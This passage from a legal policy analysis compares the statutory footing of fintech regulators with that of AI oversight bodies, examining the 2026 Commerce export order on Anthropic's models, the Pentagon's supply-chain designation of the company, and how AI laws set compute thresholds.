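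The value of a charter also depends on how much state law it displaces. In August 2026, ten states sued to stop OCC rules that override state laws requiring banks to pay interest on mortgage escrow accounts, which hold borrowers' money for taxes and insurance (Finkelstein 2026, *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption*). Critics see a return to an approach that Congress curtailed after the financial crisis (Sanneh 2026, *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court*). If the OCC wins, every charter it has already granted becomes more valuable, and the states lose more authority over firms they had no part in licensing.

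### The CFPB's power to add firms

Congress created the CFPB in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act and expected consumer finance to change. The Bureau can sue most companies that break federal consumer finance law. It can also supervise some companies, which means sending examiners to inspect their records before anyone has proved a violation. Congress named three nonbank markets for supervision regardless of a firm's size: mortgages, private student loans and payday loans. For other markets, it let the Bureau supervise "larger participants" and define them by rule. This is a limited update clause because it adds firms to inspect without creating new duties toward customers.

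Between 2012 and 2015, the Bureau used the clause for five markets: credit reporting, debt collection, student loan servicing, international money transfers and car loans. It added no others for the next nine years, while payment apps became an everyday way to send money.

In November 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule to supervise payment apps run by nonbank companies that handled at least 50 million consumer payments a year, up from 5 million in the proposal. The Bureau expected the rule to reach seven companies, and argued that people who used the apps like bank accounts should have similar protection. Opponents replied that the Bureau had not shown a need for more supervision, that it had grouped together quite different services, and that states already licensed many of the companies.

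Two technology trade groups challenged the rule in court in January 2025, but Congress repealed it before the case was decided. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent rule by a simple majority in each house, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. The Senate voted 51 to 47 for repeal and the House 219 to 211, and President Trump signed it on May 9, 2025, four months after the rule took effect.

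The repeal also bars later directors from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law, and courts have not settled how different a second attempt would have to be. Had the Bureau never issued the rule, it could still do so today. The Act therefore makes it risky to use an update clause shortly before a change of government.

### Supervising one firm at a time

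Dodd-Frank also lets the Bureau supervise any nonbank consumer finance company outside the named markets if it has reasonable cause to determine that the company's conduct "poses risks to consumers." The Bureau must notify the company and let it respond, but it does not need to define a market or set a threshold. This power would be useful for supervising a small company with an unusual and dangerous product.

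The Bureau barely used this supervisory power until 2022, when Director Rohit Chopra announced that it would. In December 2024 it ordered supervision of Google's payments subsidiary, based on customer complaints about fraud and errors. Google sued the same day, objecting that it had already closed the US service in question. That objection is reasonable because Congress meant the power for current risks, although the statute also covers past conduct. The Bureau withdrew the order in May 2025 under new leadership. That August it proposed to use the power only where conduct was highly likely to cause significant harm to consumers.

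A later director could loosen that standard again. The statute's broad wording would remain, as would the disagreement about what counts as a risk.

### Guidance on wage advances and installment loans

The Bureau used guidance to decide whether two other products fell within the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which requires lenders to disclose the cost of credit.

Earned wage access lets workers collect part of their pay before payday. A worker might take $100 one week before payday and pay $3 for instant delivery. If the advance is a loan and the fee is part of its cost, the annual rate is about 156 percent (3 percent × 365/7), but if the worker is collecting money already earned, there is no loan rate to disclose.

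In 2020, the Bureau said that certain earned wage access programs, offered through employers at no charge to workers, were not credit. In July 2024 it proposed to treat earned wage access as credit and to count most tips and instant-delivery fees as part of the cost. In December 2025 it instead advised that programs meeting certain conditions, including repayment through payroll, are not credit, even if the worker pays a fee. Congress did not change the definition of credit during this period.

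"Buy now, pay later" loans typically let a shopper pay in four installments without interest. The Truth in Lending Act generally covers loans that carry a finance charge or have more than four installments, so these loans fall just outside it. The Act covers credit card issuers more broadly. In May 2024 the Bureau interpreted "card" to include the digital accounts shoppers use to take out these loans, which gave shoppers the right to dispute charges and obtain refunds. A fintech trade group sued, arguing that the Bureau had imposed new duties without the required procedure. The Bureau withdrew the interpretation in May 2025, and the court never decided whether a digital account can be a credit card.

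States were free to disagree with the Bureau on both products. New York's attorney general sued two earned wage access companies, DailyPay and MoneyLion, in April 2025, and the state enacted a licensing law for buy now, pay later lenders the next month. However, a company that follows a Bureau interpretation of the Truth in Lending Act in good faith has a defense against liability under that Act, even if the Bureau later withdraws the interpretation.

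### Which instruments lasted

| Instrument | What it achieved | How long it lasted | Who could challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC charter without deposits | No charters by June 2021 | The regulation remains | States, but only once they faced actual harm |
| OCC trust charters | 21 charters now at stake in court | Since 2021, with a lawsuit pending | Competing banks, and perhaps states |
| CFPB payment app rule | Brought about seven firms under supervision | Four months | The firms in court, or Congress |
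| CFPB order on Google | Brought one firm under supervision | Five months | The firm |
| CFPB buy now, pay later guidance | Refund and dispute rights for shoppers | About nine months in effect | Lenders |
| CFPB wage access guidance of 2025 | Spared qualifying programs from loan disclosures | Until the Bureau withdraws it | Workers who sue a provider |

The change of administration in 2025 explains much of this pattern, since new leaders favored the OCC's policy and opposed the CFPB's. But opponents of the two policies also had different access to court. A company that the CFPB wants to supervise knows immediately and can show what compliance will cost. A company that receives an OCC charter has no reason to sue. The states had to wait for a harm that a court would recognize, and borrowers who might lose the protection of a state interest cap may not know that anyone has applied for a charter.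 By the time ICBA sued, Anchorage had held its charter for more than five years.

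## The powers AI oversight bodies have, and those borrowed from other laws

Most of the bodies that oversee advanced AI, unlike financial regulators, have no statute of their own whose reach can be disputed. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no law establishing broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI, and Congress has not passed one since. US officials who wanted binding power over AI developers have therefore borrowed it from laws on exports, industrial production and military purchasing.

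### What each body may do

| Body | Legal basis | Main tasks | Can it compel developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department decision | Tests models and supports voluntary standards | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision | Tests models and studies risks and safeguards | No |
| EU AI Office | European Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act | Supervises providers of general-purpose models | Yes |
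| California Office of Emergency Services | State statute of 2025 | Collects incident reports and risk summaries | Developers must report to it, but it cannot block a release |
| New York office for frontier AI | State statute, with duties from 2027 | Collects reports and writes rules | Developers must report to it, but it cannot block a release |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress has authorized this Commerce Department agency to study AI and develop voluntary standards, but not to regulate companies. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that CAISI tests models before release under agreements with the major developers, and has examined what models can do without their safeguards. Developers are not legally required to sign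 these agreements.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and also depends on developers' consent for access to their systems. In a December 2025 report, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), the institute said it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, worked with both the US government and the UK institute to test the safeguards on its Fable 5 model before releasing it in June 2026. If either institute finds a serious problem, it can warn the developer, advise ministers or publish its findings, but it cannot delay the release.

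The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. The European Commission created it by a decision in January 2024, and the office now exercises the powers over general-purpose models that the AI Act later gave the Commission. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act made these powers available from August 2, 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. The Act does not create a licensing regime for these models, so a provider can release one without the office's permission.

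California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which fought the OCC over fintech charters, and lets the office write rules.

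### New names and missions in 2025

The British and American institutes both changed name and mission in 2025, and neither change needed a vote in the legislature.

In February 2025 the UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on threats such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed its American counterpart and made it the industry's main contact in the federal government. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome to American companies.

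The Commerce Department set up the American institute in late 2023 to help carry out President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but the institute survived because it relied on the department's general powers. For the same reason, the next commerce secretary was free to redirect it.

This flexibility helps a young institute. Both bodies could drop work that new ministers considered a distraction and keep their technical staff and testing agreements. But a minister could end the testing just as easily. The EU AI Office is better protected, because even if the Commission renamed or reorganized it, the Commission would still have the duties and powers in the AI Act until the EU's legislature changed them. Bills in Congress would give CAISI a basis in statute too.

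### Executive Order 14409 and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) reports that the order told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework by August 1 for developers to work with the government before releasing a frontier model. A developer could give officials access to a model up to 30 days before its release and work with them to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI." However, Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the order expressly states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing" or preclearance.

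The President could not have gone much further by executive order alone. An order can direct how agencies use their existing powers, but it cannot impose a new duty on private companies unless a statute supports it.

The same limit applies to the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that the President announced on October 4. The Washington Examiner's October 2026 report *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the task force's leader. A task force can coordinate agencies and press them to act, but it can compel a developer only if an agency finds the power in an existing law. The Commerce Department had already shown in June how an agency could do this.

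### The export order of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a related model, Mythos 5, to a small group of cybersecurity teams and infrastructure companies. Three days later, it received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a license. The restriction applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

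The document was an "is informed" letter. Exporters normally consult public regulations to see whether they need a license to send an item to a particular country or user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that administers these rules, can also send a single company a letter requiring a license for specified transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment, and other companies may never see the letter. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

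HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic could apply for a license and that the controls would last until BIS revised or withdrew them. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the company faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The controls put two AI models under their own licensing regime ten days after the President had disclaimed mandatory licensing.

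### What the export statute was written for

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 as part of that year's defense bill. The Act and its regulations cover products, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. Lawmakers had in mind an identifiable thing that one party sends to another, such as a machine tool, a program or a set of drawings. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that a hosted AI model stays on servers in the United States and only the ability to use it crosses the border.

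The regulations do cover some transfers that never leave the country. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its California office, this legally counts as an export to the engineer's home country, called a "deemed export." The June letter relied on this idea to cover foreigners inside the United States.

The letter cited two provisions, which the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security and that the government has identified through an interagency process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later testified that the letter itself had gone through no interagency review, so it is doubtful that the government had identified the models that way.

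The other provision concerns military intelligence agencies in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That provision is an odd basis for an order that also covered a schoolteacher in Canada. The letter did not explain which military intelligence use it was meant to prevent.

### Was access to the models an export?

Lawyers who examined the order disagreed mainly about what Anthropic was supposed to have exported. There are three candidates.

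The model's weights are the easiest case, since they are a file that someone could copy and send abroad. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would have affected some of the company's foreign employees and hardly anyone else. Rozenshtein adds that such a control might have shut out researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

A second possibility is that the model's answers are exports. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers an answer that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. The Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the models, not particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help produce. This theory would also support a narrower order than the one Commerce issued. Most answers from a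 general-purpose model have nothing to do with weapons, so a ban on all foreign access makes sense only if Anthropic's filters could not separate out the dangerous ones.

That leaves access to the running model, which is what the order actually stopped. BIS's own regulations and past statements weigh against the order on this point. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and in 2016 BIS explained that theoretical or potential access is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The regulations also let a company give a foreigner in the United States the finished, machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

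Commerce's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough access lets a competitor reproduce much of the technology, access starts to look like a transfer. But the comparison with computer programs weakens this argument because, under the regulations, the mere possibility of laborious copying does not count as a release.

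In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein infers that the House thought existing law did not clearly cover such use.

Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible" and the facts murky, but he also doubts that remote use is an export, which brings him closer to the Harvard Law Review's view that the order's basis is "novel and uncertain." He wrote before the letter became public. The letter relied on the military intelligence provision, which made the government's position harder to defend. Commerce might have had a better case if it had first amended its regulations to define access to certain models as a release, but that would have taken time and required the department to specify which models it meant.

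### The reasons the government gave

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter did not give details of the national security concern. Officials and others later gave reasons, but their accounts differ.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and resorted to export controls when the company refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in comments to Fox Business (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

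Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that were already known. It said that other public models could find the same flaws and that no developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever get around. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern with the company.

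In July, Kessler told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he answered that another part of the Commerce Department handled assessments and cited CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reports. CAISI has no power to restrict a model. But if another agency acts on its assessments, developers who voluntarily test their models with CAISI may be supplying evidence for a compulsory order. This gives them a reason to share less.

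### What review was available

Anthropic had few formal ways to contest the order. *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code, exempts most export control decisions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, so BIS did not have to publish a proposal or take comments. A company also cannot bring the usual claim, made by the challengers in the airbag case, that the agency acted arbitrarily.

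The exemption may also weaken the protection that *Loper Bright* gives regulated firms. The Supreme Court based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act's section on judicial review, which does not apply here. A judge could still hear a claim that the order violated the Constitution, and perhaps one that Commerce had plainly exceeded its statutory authority, though the latter rarely succeeds. The major questions doctrine might help a challenger, but how far it applies in foreign affairs is unsettled.

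There was little review inside the government either. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but Kessler testified that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same process. More departments would therefore have reviewed a license for one foreign customer to use Fable 5 than reviewed the decision to cut off all foreign customers.

A customer sued before Anthropic did. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the models count as informational materials, which a separate emergency powers law protects from such controls. The government lifted the order a week later, so the court probably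 had little left to decide.

Anthropic negotiated an end to the controls on its models. In late June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a license. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Even then, Anthropic said it would coordinate with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more partners, according to MLex (2026). The license requirement had ended, but a less formal kind of permission remained, and no published standard explains how a developer can get it.

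### The reporting duty of 2023

The first important use of borrowed authority over AI models was much milder. In October 2023, Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, the security of their model weights and their safety test results. The order cited the Defense Production Act of 1950 as its legal basis for this requirement.

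Congress passed that Act during the Korean War so that the President could direct industry toward military needs. It also lets the government collect information from companies about the defense industrial base. Supporters of the reporting duty could say that advanced AI had become part of that base. Critics replied that a power to survey industrial capacity was a strange basis for supervising software safety. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports regular, but did not finish it before the administration changed. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the duty before any court had ruled on whether it was legal.

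The 2023 reporting duty and the 2026 export order both stretched an old statute, but a mistake would have done much less harm in 2023. A developer that had to file an unnecessary report lost some staff time, whereas the export order took two products away from customers around the world. Legislators may reasonably define a power to collect information more loosely than a power to stop a product.

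In February 2026, the government came close to using the Defense Production Act again, this time more harshly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models to the military without restrictions. He also threatened to exclude the company altogether.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The dispute behind those threats began in late 2025, when the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. By Hegseth's deadline of February 27, 2026, it still refused to drop those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

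On that day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The department formally designated Anthropic a risk under two statutes, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
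|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense legislation of 2010 | Procurement security law of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions and other subversion | A longer list that includes "manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Decision | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25, 2026 |

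Congress wrote the older provision because the global trade in information technology had exposed military systems to attack. Two years later, the Defense Department's instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements." The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic did not fit the definition.

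Judge Rita Lin found the evidence thin. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during military operations. By then, neither side disputed that the company could not access a model once the military had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company, one of his senior officials wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

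Lin also found procedural failures. The statute allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and nothing in the record showed which measures the department had considered. The statute also does not let the secretary bar contractors from dealing with a company on unrelated work. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing it was entitled to.

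The appeals court in Washington applied the broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Anthropic could not change an installed model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the military would need new versions. The majority therefore thought the department could reasonably worry that a future Claude would refuse some lawful military tasks. It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

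Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage," and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion, which does not include an open refusal to sign a contract. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's reading is defensible from dictionary definitions, and Congress did choose "any person" over "an adversary." But it barely limits what the word covers. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so almost any of them could qualify as a supply chain risk, and the main protection would be the secretary's restraint. The CFTC lost the election contracts case with a similarly broad reading of "involve."

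The government's concern is more persuasive than its use of the statute. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. An army can reasonably refuse to depend on such a supplier. But Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, and it did not need to designate Anthropic a security risk to do that. The designation also let the department keep the company's products out of other contractors' military work.

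Both rulings remain in effect. The department may keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems, but it cannot enforce the wider ban on contractors' dealings with the company. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The chip rule of November 2026

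The Commerce Department handled another form of remote access more conventionally. Chinese AI companies had been renting computing power from data centers outside China, which let them use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

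This also extends export control to a service, but it has a stronger legal basis than the June order. A chip is a physical item shipped to a data center, so the department can attach conditions to the shipment without claiming that the rental itself is an export. The rule is also public and applies to every company in the same position.

The department issued it as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before considering public comments. The department therefore had a way to act quickly without a private letter. A published rule would have been harder to write for the June case, where officials were responding to one weakness in one new model. But they could have published the order and their reasons once Anthropic had closed off access, when there was little left to keep secret.

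The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. A rule that could cause such delays gives companies a strong reason to find ways around its wording, for example by spreading their work over many data centers so that none supplies a "significant" amount.

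### Speed against notice and review

The government's case for speed is that some harms are irreversible, so an agency that waits for proof may act too late. Hoefer, who otherwise criticizes how Commerce acted, accepts that nobody can "un-export a capability once it has proliferated." Ordinary rulemaking can take most of a year, by Mark and Scher's figures, whereas Fable 5 had been public for three days. Advance notice could also prompt hostile users to hurry.

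This argument is strongest for a model whose weights are about to become public, because no order can recall them afterward. It is weaker for a model on the developer's own servers. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours and could have done so a few days later, after a short hearing on the disputed facts. Attackers might have used those days, so the government may still have been right to act first. But the urgency on June 12 does not explain why nobody outside the government could test its evidence eight days later.

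The appeals court's decision in the Pentagon case shows how a law can allow for both. The judges excused the lack of advance notice partly because the department sent Anthropic its supporting materials two weeks after the designation, considered the company's response and gave a decision in June. Anthropic thought this process was inadequate, and the secretary was judging his own decision, but it was still more than the export rules guaranteed.

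Critics of the June order had differing views on regulation. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a writer who supports AI oversight called export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked in *The Fable Fiasco* whether the government could now shut down an American AI company's products whenever someone reported a vulnerability. CEPA, a foreign policy institute, noted that the order gave no transition period and hurt people who were using the models to defend computer systems. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

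The objection about equal treatment is harder to answer than the one about notice. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. If those models were comparable, the order denied foreign attackers very little, and if they were not, the government could have said what made Fable 5 different. As Hoefer points out, officials could restrict any model with a dangerous capability, or only models that add to what is already available. Commerce did not say which test it used. The first is easier to apply and would cover nearly every frontier model, while the second requires thorough knowledge of the world's other models.

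Members of Congress from both parties questioned the bureau's priorities in July. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. The bureau wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Yet while it tried out a doubtful power, it had not used its established power to add names to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

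Kessler also explained what the June order meant for the voluntary framework. When Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in Executive Order 14409. A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model for testing has to consider that the bureau could limit the model's spread if it declines, although Congress has never voted to require the test.

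## Writing the definition of what is regulated

The Commerce Department had to argue that using a model counts as an export, and the Pentagon had to argue that training a model can be a way to "manipulate" it. A legislature that writes an AI statute can spare officials such arguments, but it has to choose a trigger, the fact that brings a model or a company under the law. The trigger can be the amount of computation used in training, the model's measured capabilities, the developer's size or spending, or the use someone makes of the model.

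An ideal trigger for regulation is one that developers can measure, regulators can check, and firms cannot easily avoid, and that still tracks danger after the technology changes. No single trigger does well on all four criteria, so most legislatures have combined two.

### The triggers in current laws and bills

The EU's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs, single calculations such as multiplications), the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on the provider. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it, based on evidence such as benchmark results and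 the number of business users.

California's SB 53 sets the compute threshold ten times higher. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law covers models trained on broad data, designed for a wide range of tasks, and trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

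New York's original RAISE Act used a different definition, which required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, and also covered some smaller models derived from larger ones. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment removed the cost test and the clause on derived models, and adopted California's revenue figure. Illinois followed in July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the three states' definitions nearly identical.

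The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, would add a test based on spending. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with cosponsors from both parties on July 23, and it went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| Law or bill | Models covered | Developers with the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Every provider of such a model |
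| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10²⁶ operations | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

President Trump's June 2026 executive order on a voluntary framework for frontier models doesn't specify how much computation makes a model a frontier model. It leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

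### Compute thresholds

Legislators chose computation mainly because regulators can observe it early. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so a government can leave small firms and ordinary users alone. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators can follow those few companies by tracking the resources they need. Researchers have also found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the computation used in training and the resulting model's performance, so a government can estimate roughly how capable a model will be before it is finished.

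A developer can calculate the compute used in a training run from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. A regulator can compare the result with the developer's logs and with records from the data center. Outsiders usually have to estimate it.

A compute threshold is only a proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research identifies models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as likely to cause a catastrophe. They examine SB 1047, a California bill that included this threshold and that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill's supporters mostly wanted a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

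What counts as training can decide whether the law applies. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so that it learns to predict text from a vast collection. The developer then spends 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems correctly. The total is

7 × 10²⁵ + 4 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all count later training toward their threshold, which puts this model 10 percent above it. If they counted only pretraining, the model would be 30 percent below. Counting later training makes no difference to whether the model is over the EU's threshold, because pretraining alone is seven times that threshold.

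This choice mattered little when legislators first proposed compute thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that pretraining then accounted for roughly 99 percent of total compute, and reported estimates of 80 to 90 percent by mid-2025. If later training makes up a share *s* of the total, a law that ignores it does not apply until total compute reaches 10²⁶ / (1 − *s*). That total is 1.01 × 10²⁶ when *s* is 1 percent, 1.25 × 10²⁶ when *s* is 20 percent, and 1.57 × 10²⁶ in the example above, where *s* is 36 percent.

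Counting later training closes this gap but leaves other questions unsettled. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether computation counts if a run crashes and the developer repeats part of it, or if an experimental technique fails to improve the model. Some future models may also keep learning after release. If the law counts that learning, a model could cross the threshold months after customers started using it. If states answer such questions differently, a model could fall under the law in California but not in New York, even though both statutes set the same threshold.

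Another difficulty arises when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a small company adapts it with a few hundred dollars' worth of training. The FRONTIER Act counts the original run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." On one reading, the small company has now trained a frontier model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines address this by generally treating a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training. A similar rule would improve the American texts.

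The FRONTIER Act's counting clause also has a flaw. The clause includes any "other substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Such changes may involve no training. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count anyway because the bill names them, but a developer who invents another way to improve a model after pretraining could argue that the new method does not count.

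### Distillation and computation at the time of use

A small model distilled from a large one's answers can stay far below a compute threshold, as a rough calculation shows. Training takes about six operations per parameter (a single weight) for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Generating text takes about two. If a model with 1 trillion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens, that takes

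2 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹² = 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training a model with 30 billion parameters on this text takes

6 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10¹² = 9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The small model is at 9 percent of the EU threshold and less than 1 percent of the American one. If the compute the large model used to generate text counts too, the total is 1.09 × 10²⁵, just over the EU threshold. The AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. But a company that distills a rival's model may not know how large that model is. If it doesn't, it cannot calculate the total, and a regulator will struggle to check it.

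A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that New York's law originally covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The amendment made it easier for developers to follow one definition in both New York and California, but it also removed the only state provision written to address distillation as a way around the threshold. California's law acknowledges that smaller systems may pose risks in future, according to ZwillGen.

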